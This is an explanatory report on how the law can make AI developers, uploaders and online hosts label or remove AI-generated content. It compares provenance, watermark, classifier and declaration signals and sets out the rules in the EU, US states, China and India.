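# Making online platforms enforce rules on AI-generated content

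## AI developers, uploaders and hosts: who can carry out a content rule

Generative AI systems produce pictures, video, speech and text that viewers readily mistake for a record of real events or for the work of a person. Lawmakers have responded with rules, some requiring a notice that AI made the content and others requiring the removal of particular material, such as sexual images of a real person who never agreed to them. A legislator can assign these duties to the AI developer, the uploader or the host. The developer makes the system that generates the content, the uploader posts it, and the host, such as a social network or a video site, stores and distributes what its users post.

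Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, observed that regulators had mostly focused on companies that make AI generators and much less on the services where the output circulates. The roles can overlap, since Google and Meta both build generators and run hosting platforms, and OpenAI began to do the same in autumn 2025. The roles are still worth distinguishing because each comes with different knowledge and powers.

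### One video, from prompt to repost

Suppose someone uses a commercial video generator to make a clip of a town's mayor falsely announcing that the tap water is poisoned.

An AI developer knows that a clip is synthetic when its own servers generate it. It can attach a record of origin to the file, hide a signal in the picture, and keep a log for later matching. It does not know where the clip will go, or whether the user means it as a hoax or as a scene in a comedy. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI developers, which it calls "providers", to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. But a person who downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer can often delete the marking code.

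Only the uploader knows both how a clip was made and what it is for, and can state this in a caption or conceal it. The AI Act also covers some uploaders. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "deployers" must disclose deep fakes. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. An advertising agency that fakes a celebrity therefore has to disclose it, while a private hoaxer who posts a fake clip of the mayor may not have to under this requirement.

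The clip then reaches a video site, which re-encodes it into several sizes and formats so that it plays on old phones and slow connections. Re-encoding creates new files, which lose whatever the developer attached to the original unless the site's software copies it across. The site has the account's history and can see how fast the clip is spreading, but it can tell how the clip was made only from some signal in or around the file. It can add a notice beside the picture, stop recommending the clip or remove it.

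A video site could write its own label into downloaded files, but a viewer who records the screen captures only picture and sound. Even without screen recording, the metadata that many services rely on for labelling was gone when Mantzarlis saved an AI-generated video to a laptop and uploaded it to a different platform. Cropping also defeated the labels.

Finally, the viewer posts the copy on a social network. The viewer may believe the clip of the mayor is real, and would then wrongly say no if asked whether it was made with AI. The video site may have labelled the clip days ago, but the file arrives with no history, so the social network does not receive that label. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) reports that the Commission's 2024 election guidelines for the largest platforms recommend that labels persist when users share a post, but only on the same platform.

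The AI developer knows most about the clip's origin but can't control who sees it, and those who can must rely on information that others left in the file.

### The four signals a host can use

**Provenance data** is information attached to a file about where it came from and how it changed. The main industry standard is C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials. A generator that follows it writes a record naming the tool into the file's metadata. It also computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture or sound, and signs both with a cryptographic key. A host can check the signature against a list of trusted signers and recompute the hash. If both checks pass, the host knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the clip since.

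The record is easy to lose, because any program that writes a new file without copying the metadata removes it, even by accident. The result looks exactly like a clip that never had a record. Forgery takes more effort. Nobody can alter a signed record unnoticed, but a forger can remove it and sign a false one with another key. A forger can also film a screen with a camera that signs its recordings, which puts a valid signature on a misleading picture.

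**A watermark** is a signal in the content itself, so it can remain after the metadata is lost. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes that people do not notice but detection software can find. Heavy compression, added noise or a pass through another AI model may weaken a watermark until the detector misses it. Someone who wants to discredit authentic footage can also make a trivial edit to it with a tool that adds a watermark, and the detector may well report the footage as AI-generated. A host can read only the watermarks it has a detector for.

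**An AI classifier** estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. It needs no cooperation from the developer, so it is the only technical signal available for a home-made clip with no marks. Its output is a probability, and the host has to pick a cut-off, which is hard because even a low error rate can produce many false labels. In a hypothetical million uploads, of which 50,000 are AI-made, a classifier that catches 90% of the AI-made clips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would label 45,000 clips correctly and 9,500 wrongly, so about one label in six would be false. If only 10,000 of the million were AI-made, the same classifier would produce 9,000 correct labels and 9,900 false ones. People can also alter a clip until its score drops, and new generators may leave traces that were not in the classifier's training data.

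**The uploader's own declaration** is usually a switch or tick box in the upload form. It costs little and can capture facts that no software could recover, such as which part of a scene is synthetic. It fails when the uploader lies, forgets or does not know that the material is AI-generated. People can also falsely declare genuine material to be AI-generated, and Sekwenz warns that in politics this may become a strategy of denial.

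Because the signals fail in different ways, regulators have begun to ask for more than one. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for Article 50, from March 2026, generally called for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with optional logging or fingerprinting (storing a compact summary of each output for later matching). This helps hosts identify clips from developers who comply, but hosts can conclude very little from the absence of a mark on other clips.

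### What a law can ask of a host

The possible duties run from nothing at all to full responsibility for every post:

1. *No duty.* The host labels or removes what it likes under its own terms of service.
2. *Notice and takedown.* The host must act once someone reports an item, and need not look for it first. This suits wrongs that a reader can recognise, such as a victim's own image. It suits AI origin badly, since the person reporting often cannot tell either.
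3. *Reading and showing existing marks.* The host checks uploads for provenance data or watermarks in recognised formats, keeps them through re-encoding and turns them into a visible label, meaning a notice that people can see. It makes no judgement of its own about the content.
4. *Asking uploaders to declare.* The host must put the question and display the answer. The software is simpler than for reading marks, but the duty reaches every upload, marked or not, and it raises the matter of what to do about false answers.
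5. *Proactive detection.* The host must search for AI content without waiting for a report or a mark. In practice that means classifiers, and the host takes on their errors.
6. *Liability for each post.* The host pays whenever an offending item appears, however careful it was. This gives it a strong reason to delete anything doubtful, and lawyers call the resulting loss of lawful speech collateral censorship.

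A systemic-risk duty requires the host to assess and reduce the risks of its whole service, without making it liable for any single post. A regulator can accept several of the measures above as ways of meeting this duty.

Bills often conflate a duty to label with a duty to remove. Labelling depends on how someone made the clip, while removal normally depends on whether the clip breaks the law. The use of AI may not matter for removal, since a defamatory video is defamatory whether it was made with an actor or an AI model. A labelling rule also needs a threshold. Sekwenz lists videos with AI subtitles, automatic filters, corrected voices or replaced backgrounds, which all involve AI but rarely deceive anyone. The draft code tried to address part of this problem with separate icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" material.

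Wrongly removing genuine footage takes it away from the public, while wrongly labelling it leads people to disbelieve what they can still see, which helps anyone the footage embarrasses. Labelling errors happen at scale. In one analysis of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok that Sekwenz cites, 37.3% of the videos that researchers checked by hand were benign but carried a warning.

Hosts report far more removals than labels for synthetic media. In the EU's database of moderation decisions, Sekwenz found about 153 million entries for synthetic media from September 2023 to April 2026, nearly all from Facebook and Instagram. About 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion and 1.4 million a label. The entries cannot be used to calculate a rate of labelling, since they do not establish that a host acted because the material was synthetic, and they omit labels outside the reporting system.

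### The American starting point: Section 230

American law on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a go-between for what its users do, took its present shape in reaction to two lawsuits over early online services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a federal trial court in 1991 compared CompuServe, which had no editorial control over the forum at issue, to a newsstand. Defamation law holds such a distributor liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, what it is carrying. In 1995 a New York state court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, which used screening software and "Board Leaders" to delete offensive messages. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to moderate, and was therefore as liable for libel as a newspaper. Together, the two rulings gave online services a legal incentive not to moderate.

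Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling backward, and he and Ron Wyden wrote the provision that Congress enacted in 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars anyone from treating a host as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a host from civil liability for restricting, in good faith, access to material that it finds objectionable. It has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law and one for intellectual property, which is why copyright could have its own takedown system. The section preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws, but Congress can still impose a new duty.

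Courts have read the first protection broadly since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997. An unknown user had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran argued that once he had complained, AOL had to remove the posts (takedown), tell users that they were deceptive (labelling) and screen for similar ones (proactive detection). The federal appeals court rejected all three demands. It reasoned that liability triggered by a complaint would push services to restrict speech and discourage them from policing themselves.

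If a state law required hosts to label AI content, courts applying Section 230 would ask whether the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the information came from someone else. The second question is the difficult one. In a 2008 case against MySpace, an appeals court counted decisions about monitoring, screening and deleting users' material as a publisher's work, and a duty to find AI videos would require monitoring. However, the Congressional Research Service describes a 2016 ruling that let a failure-to-warn claim proceed because the defendant had learned of the danger offline and could have warned its users without removing anything or changing how it monitored posts. A duty to read and show existing marks falls between these cases, because the host would not have to remove anything but would learn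 of the AI origin from the upload itself.

A label is the host's own statement, and Section 230 protects a host only against liability for information from others. The good-faith protection covers restricting access to material but does not mention commenting on it. A host that deletes the mayor clip therefore has stronger statutory protection than one that leaves it up with a label, at least if the label turns out to be wrong.

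### The European starting point: the DSA

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, a host is not liable for what users store with it as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or acts quickly to remove or block the content once it does. This conditional protection is called a safe harbour. A host that knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly loses it, whereas under *Zeran* a host stays protected even after a complaint. According to the law firm Freshfields, a notice gives a host this knowledge if it includes the exact location of the content and substantiated reasons why it is illegal. General awareness that people may misuse the service does not count. Article 7 addresses the Prodigy problem by letting a host keep its protection when it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

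Article 8 bars any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extends this ban to obligations that amount to monitoring in practice. Authorities may still order a host to act against specific items.

A labelling duty fits neither article well. Article 6 concerns removing or blocking illegal content, and most AI-made video is lawful. A deep fake arguably becomes illegal content when a business posts it without the disclosure that the AI Act requires, but the same clip from a private person might stay lawful, and the host cannot easily tell the two apart. Even then, the exemption depends on taking the clip down, although only a label was missing. A law that made every host run a classifier over every upload would look very much like general monitoring, which Article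 8 prohibits. It is less clear whether an automatic check for existing marks would too, since it covers all uploads but does not assess what they show.

The EU's Digital Services Act separates "due diligence" duties from liability. For the largest platforms, Article 35 lists prominent markings on deceptive synthetic media among the possible measures against systemic risk. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a platform that only disseminates other people's AI content is not a deployer and bears no liability under that Act. In non-binding guidelines, the Commission "strongly encouraged" such platforms to preserve marks that others have applied.

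## What current laws require of platforms

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act places no duty on hosts, while India's IT Rules require a large host to ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, check the answers and remove some items within two hours. The EU's Digital Services Act, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, the provenance laws of Utah and California, and China's labelling measures fall between these two in how much they require of hosts.

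### Why the AI Act does not reach hosts

Article 50 of the AI Act sets four transparency obligations, each binding either a provider (the AI developer) or a deployer. A host that only passes on other people's clips is neither, because it has no authority over the AI system that made them. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission defines authority as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. When a user uploads the fake clip of the mayor to a video site, the site has not decided to use the AI system or how to use it.

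This exclusion depends on what a company does with each clip. Google is a provider when its own generator makes the clip, but only a host when someone uploads to YouTube a clip made elsewhere. A social network that retrains another company's generator and offers it under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system. A network that uses its own generator to make deep fakes for an advertisement is both provider and deployer.

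Leaving hosts out creates a practical difficulty because Article 50(5) requires a clear disclosure no later than a person's first exposure to the content, and a social network's interface determines what people see first. The Commission expects deployers to address this with proportionate measures, such as contract terms with distributing partners. An advertising agency could get such a term from a broadcaster, but is much less likely to get one from a social network that offers the same terms to millions of customers. Without one, the agency would have to put the notice in the picture or rely on any disclosure setting the network provides.

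The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, although the law firm Paul, Weiss notes a deferral to 2 December 2026 that affects the duty to mark output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry. National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the Commission. They cannot fine a platform that only hosts content under Article 50 for showing a deep fake without a label. Some hosts label anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that YouTube had begun labelling AI videos automatically before the rules took effect.

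### What the DSA adds

The DSA fills part of this gap for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before they launch a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover, among other things, the spread of illegal content and effects on elections, fundamental rights and minors. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

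Article 35(1)(k) describes one possible measure, in which the host prominently marks generated or manipulated images, audio or video that closely resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The host also gives users an easy way to flag such material. The measure is not limited to AI-generated material, so it also covers footage doctored with ordinary editing software. It applies regardless of who made the material, so it can cover private hoaxers, whom Article 50 leaves out.

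However, Article 35 lists measures that a host *may* use where they apply. The host can choose others if it can justify the choice to the Commission and to the independent auditor who must examine its compliance every year. One unlabelled video of the mayor would not breach the DSA. The Commission would have to show that the host had failed to assess the risk from such videos or had responded inadequately. It could then fine the host up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum percentage in Article 50 cases. Platforms with fewer than 45 million users have no duties under Articles 34 and 35.

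The Commission has used these powers on AI content mainly to request information and open investigations. In March 2024 it sent formal requests for information to eight large services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, about how they were handling generative AI risks such as viral deep fakes. In January 2026 it opened proceedings against X over Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company xAI, after users made sexualised images of real people with it. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's functions to its service.

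The Grok case involves a host that built a generator into its own platform, so it will do little to clarify whether a host must label clips made elsewhere. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

### Removal of intimate images within 48 hours

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 covers intimate images of real people published without their consent. It applies to both authentic photographs and AI forgeries, so a host does not have to find out how an image was made before acting.

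The criminal ban on publishing non-consensual intimate images took effect immediately, while hosts had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for reports. The duty to set up this process applies to websites and apps of any size that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user content. It also applies to sites that publish such images as a regular part of their business. Email services and broadband providers are exempt.

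The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, includes enough information for the host to find it, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The host then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A cropped or recoloured copy is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately.

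The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to enforce the removal duty since 19 May 2026. A failure to comply counts as a breach of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC can also enforce the duty against non-profit organisations, which are normally outside its jurisdiction. The Act gives victims no right to sue a host that ignores their reports. A host that removes lawful material in good faith after a report is not liable for the removal, so deleting a doubtful image is safer than keeping it. Critics of the Act object to this on free-speech grounds.

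The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), House Bill 276, contains a Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act that repeats the 48-hour duty for AI-made intimate images and would let the victim sue the host. A successful plaintiff could recover legal fees and actual damages, including for emotional distress, with punitive damages if the host acted wilfully, recklessly or maliciously. Each failure to act on a notice would be a separate violation.

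The bill also protects a host from liability if it maintained a compliant process and responded to notices in good faith. The complaint must set out specific facts showing that the host does not qualify for this safe harbour. If an amended complaint also fails to do so, the plaintiff pays the host's legal fees. The bill states that it does not limit Section 230 or make a host liable as the publisher of someone else's material. A host could therefore still argue that Section 230 blocks a suit over failure to remove a user's post, because such a suit resembles the claim that failed in *Zeran*.

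### California and Utah: reading and showing existing marks

California's AI Transparency Act originally covered only AI developers. In 2025, Assembly Bill 853 added hosts, camera makers and model-hosting sites. The section on hosts applies from 1 January 2027. Assembly Bill 2713 replaced its 2025 wording on 30 September 2026, after copyright owners objected to a provision on downloads. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) reproduces the old wording.

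The section covers any "large online platform", meaning a public social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or stand-alone search engine. The platform must distribute content to people who did not help make it, and must have had more than 2 million unique monthly users in the past 12 months. A mass messaging service is one that lets a user send content to more than 100 people at once. The legislature left this definition unchanged when it revised the rest of the Act in Senate Bill 1000 (CalMatters, 2026).

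The new text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), gives these hosts four tasks:

1. Detect whether content on the service has provenance data embedded in it, attached to it or otherwise associated with it.
2. Show users, clearly and conspicuously, whether provenance data or a digital signature exists and which AI system or camera made or substantially altered the content.
3. Let users inspect the data, by displaying it, linking to a site that displays it or offering it as a download.
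4. Avoid knowingly stripping the data or signature, as far as technically feasible, when users upload, share or download the content.

If the clip of the mayor arrives with an intact C2PA record, the video site must show that the record exists, name the generator, and let users open the details. The site must do the same for a genuine phone recording with a signed record, so the interface can also help people prove that footage is real.

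If the clip arrives without a record, the host has no duty to act. The section does not require hosts to run a classifier, question the uploader or remove anything. It also excuses them from acting on data that does not comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. The statute names no specification, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. A developer's private watermark that follows no shared specification would probably fall outside the duty.

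Some of the revised wording is broader than the 2025 version, which covered data "embedded into or attached to" content. The new words "otherwise associated with" may also cover a record stored on a developer's server and linked to by a mark in the clip. The stripping ban now also covers downloads, which helps when people copy content from one platform to another. A host that offers provenance data for download must use a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise, a forger could take the record from a genuine news video and add it to a fake.

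How the stripping ban applies to re-encoding is less certain. A site whose software discards metadata from every upload could say that it never decided to remove any particular record. A prosecutor could answer that the company knows what its software does and that tools for copying the record to the new file already exist. The words "knowingly" and "technically feasible" could support either argument, and nobody can test them in court before January.

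Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, affects hosts indirectly by changing the rules for AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers any generator that is publicly accessible in the state, not only those with more than 1 million monthly users. The hidden disclosure that developers must put in images, video and audio also has to comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards. Hosts are therefore likely to receive more files with marks that they can read and must show.

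The bill also ended the developers' duty to offer users a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) describes the state's plan as marking AI content, having cameras mark a large share of real content, and displaying the marks online. Without the visible option, the last step depends on hosts, because a viewer who doesn't open a verification tool will learn of a clip's origin only if the host shows it.

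The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a host is in breach counts separately. A host that ignored the section for a year would owe $1.825 million if a court counted one violation a day, which is little for a service with many millions of users. The Act does not say whether each clip is its own violation. If it is, the penalty for a thousand clips would be $5 million for a single day. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can bring cases. Users cannot sue under the Act (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

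California also passed a stronger law in 2024, which required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content in the months before a vote. Litigation has blocked its enforcement, according to the committee's analysis.

Utah's Digital Content Provenance Standards Act, also part of House Bill 276, follows the California model with fewer details. It uses the same threshold of 2 million monthly users to define a large platform but leaves out file-sharing services. Large platforms must detect compliant provenance data, show that it is available, let users inspect it and not knowingly strip it. Unlike California's law, Utah's does not require the interface to name the AI system or state whether the content has a digital signature, so a platform could arguably meet the display duty with a small icon that opens the record.

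Utah's Division of Consumer Protection would enforce the Act through administrative fines or court cases, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and up to $5,000 for each violation of an order. A court could also order a host to give up money it received through a violation. The text, with amendments from both chambers, sets a start date of 1 January 2027.

### The separate rule for model-hosting sites

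California defines a model-hosting site as a website or app that lets residents of the state download a generative AI system's source code or model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), free or for payment. From 1 January 2027, such a site may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the hidden disclosures the Act requires of developers.

Senate Bill 1000 left this rule in place but probably widened its effect. When the developers' duty applied only to systems with more than 1 million monthly users, a site could argue that developers of smaller systems did not have to place disclosures. That argument is much weaker now that the duty covers every publicly accessible system.

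Compliance is difficult because the code that adds a disclosure is often separate from the model's weights. A site may list a model whose original developer included that code, alongside modified versions whose makers left it out. The word "knowingly" means that the site probably does not have to test each version. Its position would be weaker after it received a complaint that a particular version produces unmarked images.

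Senate Bill 1000 has a related procedure for licences. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the developer's system so that it no longer complies, the developer must end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, and to report back. If no satisfactory report arrives, the developer must tell the attorney general. Developers have no duty to look for violations, and the procedure does not require anyone to inform the model-hosting site, which may unknowingly keep offering the modified version.

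The penalty of $5,000 per violation applies to model-hosting sites too. But the clause that counts each day as a separate violation covers only developers, large platforms and camera makers, so a site that offers one non-compliant model for a year might owe $5,000 in total. Utah's Act has no rule for model-hosting sites. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act does not bind a site that only distributes other people's models.

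### The federal AI Labeling Act, still a bill

Senator Brian Schatz's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a national version of the duty to read and show marks. It covers services that mainly let users share or search for content, with either at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in annual gross revenue. A service needs to meet only one of these thresholds, so the bill could cover a search engine or social network that has a small audience but a rich owner.

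The bill defines AI content more narrowly than California's Act does. It covers an image, video or recording only if AI has materially changed the meaning that a reasonable person would take from it, and a reasonable person would believe that AI did not generate it. The fake mayor would meet this test, but automatic subtitles, colour filters and obvious cartoons normally would not.

Hosts would have to identify AI-generated content clearly and conspicuously whenever it carries the required machine-readable disclosure. They could not remove or tamper with the disclosure, including when content moves to another platform. They would also have to let people who share content display its provenance, and make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine footage AI-generated. The FTC would recommend strategies for countering it.

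The bill would give hosts help that the California Act does not guarantee. Developers would have to work with platforms and make detection tools available to them, with instructions and without undue financial burden. This would let hosts read watermarks they now have no detector for. The FTC could also specify technical standards, and a host that followed them would count as compliant.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have 90 days after enactment to set up a working group, which would then have a year to publish its recommendations for these standards. The host's main duty depends on disclosures that follow the standards, so hosts might have few such disclosures to read for about the first 15 months.

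The FTC would enforce the hosts' duties with the same powers and penalties as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A separate part of the bill would prohibit false disclosures and tools for removing genuine ones, with damages of up to $2,500 per act or $25,000 per violation. Federal and state attorneys general could sue over these, as could platforms that suffer harm, so a host could sue a company that sells label-removing software. The bill has no clause preempting state laws such as California's. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

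### China's three grades of label

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover services that distribute online content, without a minimum size. The host must check each file's metadata for a hidden mark, ask users to declare AI content and provide the means to do so. The notice that it puts beside the content depends on what it finds:

| What the host finds | What the notice tells viewers |
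|---|---|
| A hidden mark in the metadata that clearly shows AI origin | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden mark, but a declaration by the uploader | The content may be AI-generated |
| No hidden mark and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The grades let a host act on weak evidence without presenting it as certain. In California the clip of the mayor would get no notice once its record was gone, while in China a host that noticed traces of AI generation would have to mark it as suspected AI content. If the host used an AI classifier, a false alarm would put only a "suspected" notice on genuine footage, though the footage may still lose much of its audience's trust. The measures set no accuracy standard for this kind of detection.

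Hosts must also write their own mark into the metadata in all three cases, with their name or code and a number for the item. Another platform that receives the file can then read what the first one concluded, unless the metadata has been lost again. Uploaders must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the marks. App stores must ask app makers whether they offer AI generation and must verify their labelling materials.

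The measures contain no scale of fines. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities handle breaches under existing laws and regulations. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had led to action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items. These figures show that the state pursues uploaders through the platforms, but not how much AI content the platforms missed. Removing content also goes beyond the labelling that the measures prescribe.

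### India's declarations, checks and short deadlines

Amendments to India's IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material created or altered by computer that depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to think is real. Routine editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, is exempt if it does not materially change the meaning. Preparing documents and teaching material in good faith is also exempt.

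The labelling duties apply to "significant social media intermediaries", which are social platforms with at least 5 million registered users in India. Before such a platform displays an upload, it must ask the user whether the material is synthetic. It must then use appropriate technical measures, such as automated tools, to verify the answer. If the user's answer or the check confirms that the material is synthetic, the platform must add a clear and prominent label. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to fill at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this from the final rules.

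India's rule goes further than the California model because platforms must verify what each user tells them about whether a clip is AI-generated. If an uploader says an unmarked clip is not, truthfully or not, the platform has to assess the clip itself. In practice, this means running a classifier on a very large share of uploads. China instead requires a notice when a host detects traces of AI generation.

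The rules also shorten removal deadlines for hosts of every size, and these deadlines cover unlawful material whether or not AI made it. After a court order or a formal notice from an authorised government officer, a host has 3 hours to remove the material, down from 36. It has 2 hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48 hours, and the 2-hour limit leaves little opportunity for a person to review a disputed complaint.

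A host that breaks the rules risks losing the safe harbour in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which otherwise protects it from liability for what users post. It could then be sued or prosecuted over the posts under whatever law they violate. Under the rules, a large platform has failed in its duties if it knowingly permitted or promoted unlabelled synthetic material, or failed to act on it. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology administers the rules, but the courts decide whether a host has lost its protection in a particular case. The penalty for a breach therefore depends on the post, so a host cannot estimate it in advance as it could a California fine.

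### The laws side by side

| Law and status in December 2026 | Hosts covered | Trigger | Required action and deadline | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 50.** In force since 2 August 2026 | None that only distribute others' content | None for hosts | None; the Commission encourages hosts to preserve marks | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for developers and deployers; national authorities and the Commission |
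| **EU DSA, Articles 34 and 35.** In force | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Systemic risk from the service | Yearly risk assessment and suitable measures, which may include prominent markings | Up to 6% of turnover; European Commission |
| **US TAKE IT DOWN Act.** Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 | Public sites and apps for user content, of any size | Valid report of a non-consensual intimate image | Remove it within 48 hours and seek out known identical copies | More than $50,000 per violation; FTC |
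| **Utah Digital Content Provenance Standards Act.** Bill text sets a start date of 1 January 2027 | Social media, mass messaging and search with over 2 million monthly users | Standard-compliant provenance data | Detect and show it, allow inspection, do not knowingly strip it | Up to $2,500 per violation; Division of Consumer Protection |
| **California AI Transparency Act, hosts.** Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | As in Utah, plus file-sharing platforms | Standard-compliant provenance data | As in Utah, and name the AI system or camera | $5,000 per violation, counted daily; attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |
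| **California AI Transparency Act, model-hosting sites.** Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | Sites offering generators' code or weights for download | Knowledge that a system places no hidden disclosure | Do not offer the system | $5,000 per violation; the same enforcers |
| **US AI Labeling Act of 2026.** Bill | Sharing and search services with 10 million monthly US users or over $1.5 billion in revenue | Machine-readable disclosure in realistic AI content | Label clearly, preserve the disclosure, act against false claims of AI origin | Same FTC penalties as the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
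| **China's labelling measures.** In force since 1 September 2025 | Services that distribute online content, of any size | Hidden mark, user declaration or traces of AI generation | Add the matching notice and write a mark into the metadata | Penalties under existing laws; Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| **India's IT Rules, as amended.** In force since 20 February 2026 | Labelling: social platforms with 5 million Indian users. Removal: all hosts | Every upload; orders and complaints | Obtain and verify a declaration, and label before display; remove within 3 hours of an order or 2 hours of certain complaints | Loss of safe harbour; IT ministry and courts |

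## The case for putting the duty on hosts

Supporters of host duties start from the gaps left by a law that binds only AI developers and uploaders. A hoaxer can avoid the AI Act's marking rule by deleting the marking code from an open model, and other software can reword a text or alter an image until a detector misses it. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) expect a continuing arms race between generators and detectors. Any measurable difference between real and AI-made content can be used to train a generator that no longer shows it.

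In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) predicted early that the tools would spread. They argued that a dangerous technology tends to stay limited to a few people only if it depends on something scarce, ideally something physical such as plutonium. Making a deep fake takes knowledge and data, which spread easily whatever safeguards the first developers adopt.

Uploaders are hard to reach too. The AI Act exempts people acting in a personal capacity, and a hoaxer may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money to pay damages. Most platforms discourage people from running several accounts, but doing so is easy.

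A hoaxer still needs an audience, and large audiences gather on a few services run by known companies with money and legal departments. Those companies decide whether a mark identifying AI-generated content survives upload. In 2018 someone doctored a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to tear up the US Constitution instead of a bullseye target. An actor helped to spread a faked video of the same scene to a quarter of a million Twitter followers. A marking rule for AI developers would have done nothing if the forger used ordinary editing software, but Twitter could have labelled the forgery or slowed its spread whatever the tool.

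### Gatekeepers and least-cost avoiders

The legal theory behind this argument predates the web. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but could prevent. The standard example is accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For instance, an auditor can stop a fraudulent share sale before prosecutors learn of it by refusing to sign false accounts.

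Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet. He reports four conditions that Kraakman set for using it:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the people who commit it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other services are open to them.
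4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper who must suspect everyone has worse relations with honest customers.

A related idea from the economics of accident law is to put the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, uses this idea to argue for a duty of care on platforms, combined with procedural limits meant to preserve most of the value of users' posts. Hosts seem to fit the role because they are easy to identify and can check uploads with software, while lawsuits against anonymous users often fail.

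With labels, the comparison is less simple because no single party can do the whole job. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers mark 70% of the realistic AI clips that reach a video site, and that the site keeps and displays 90% of those marks. Viewers then see a label on 63% of the clips. If the site discards all metadata, they see none, however many clips the developers mark. A site that starts showing marks therefore adds 63 percentage points, while developers who raise their share from 70% to 80% add nine. Even so, supporters of host duties rarely want to drop the developers' duty, because hosts can display marks at the lowest cost but developers can add them at the lowest cost. A duty to read marks is also limited by how many clips developers mark, since even a perfect host in this example could label only 70% of them.

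### Kraakman's conditions applied to AI labels

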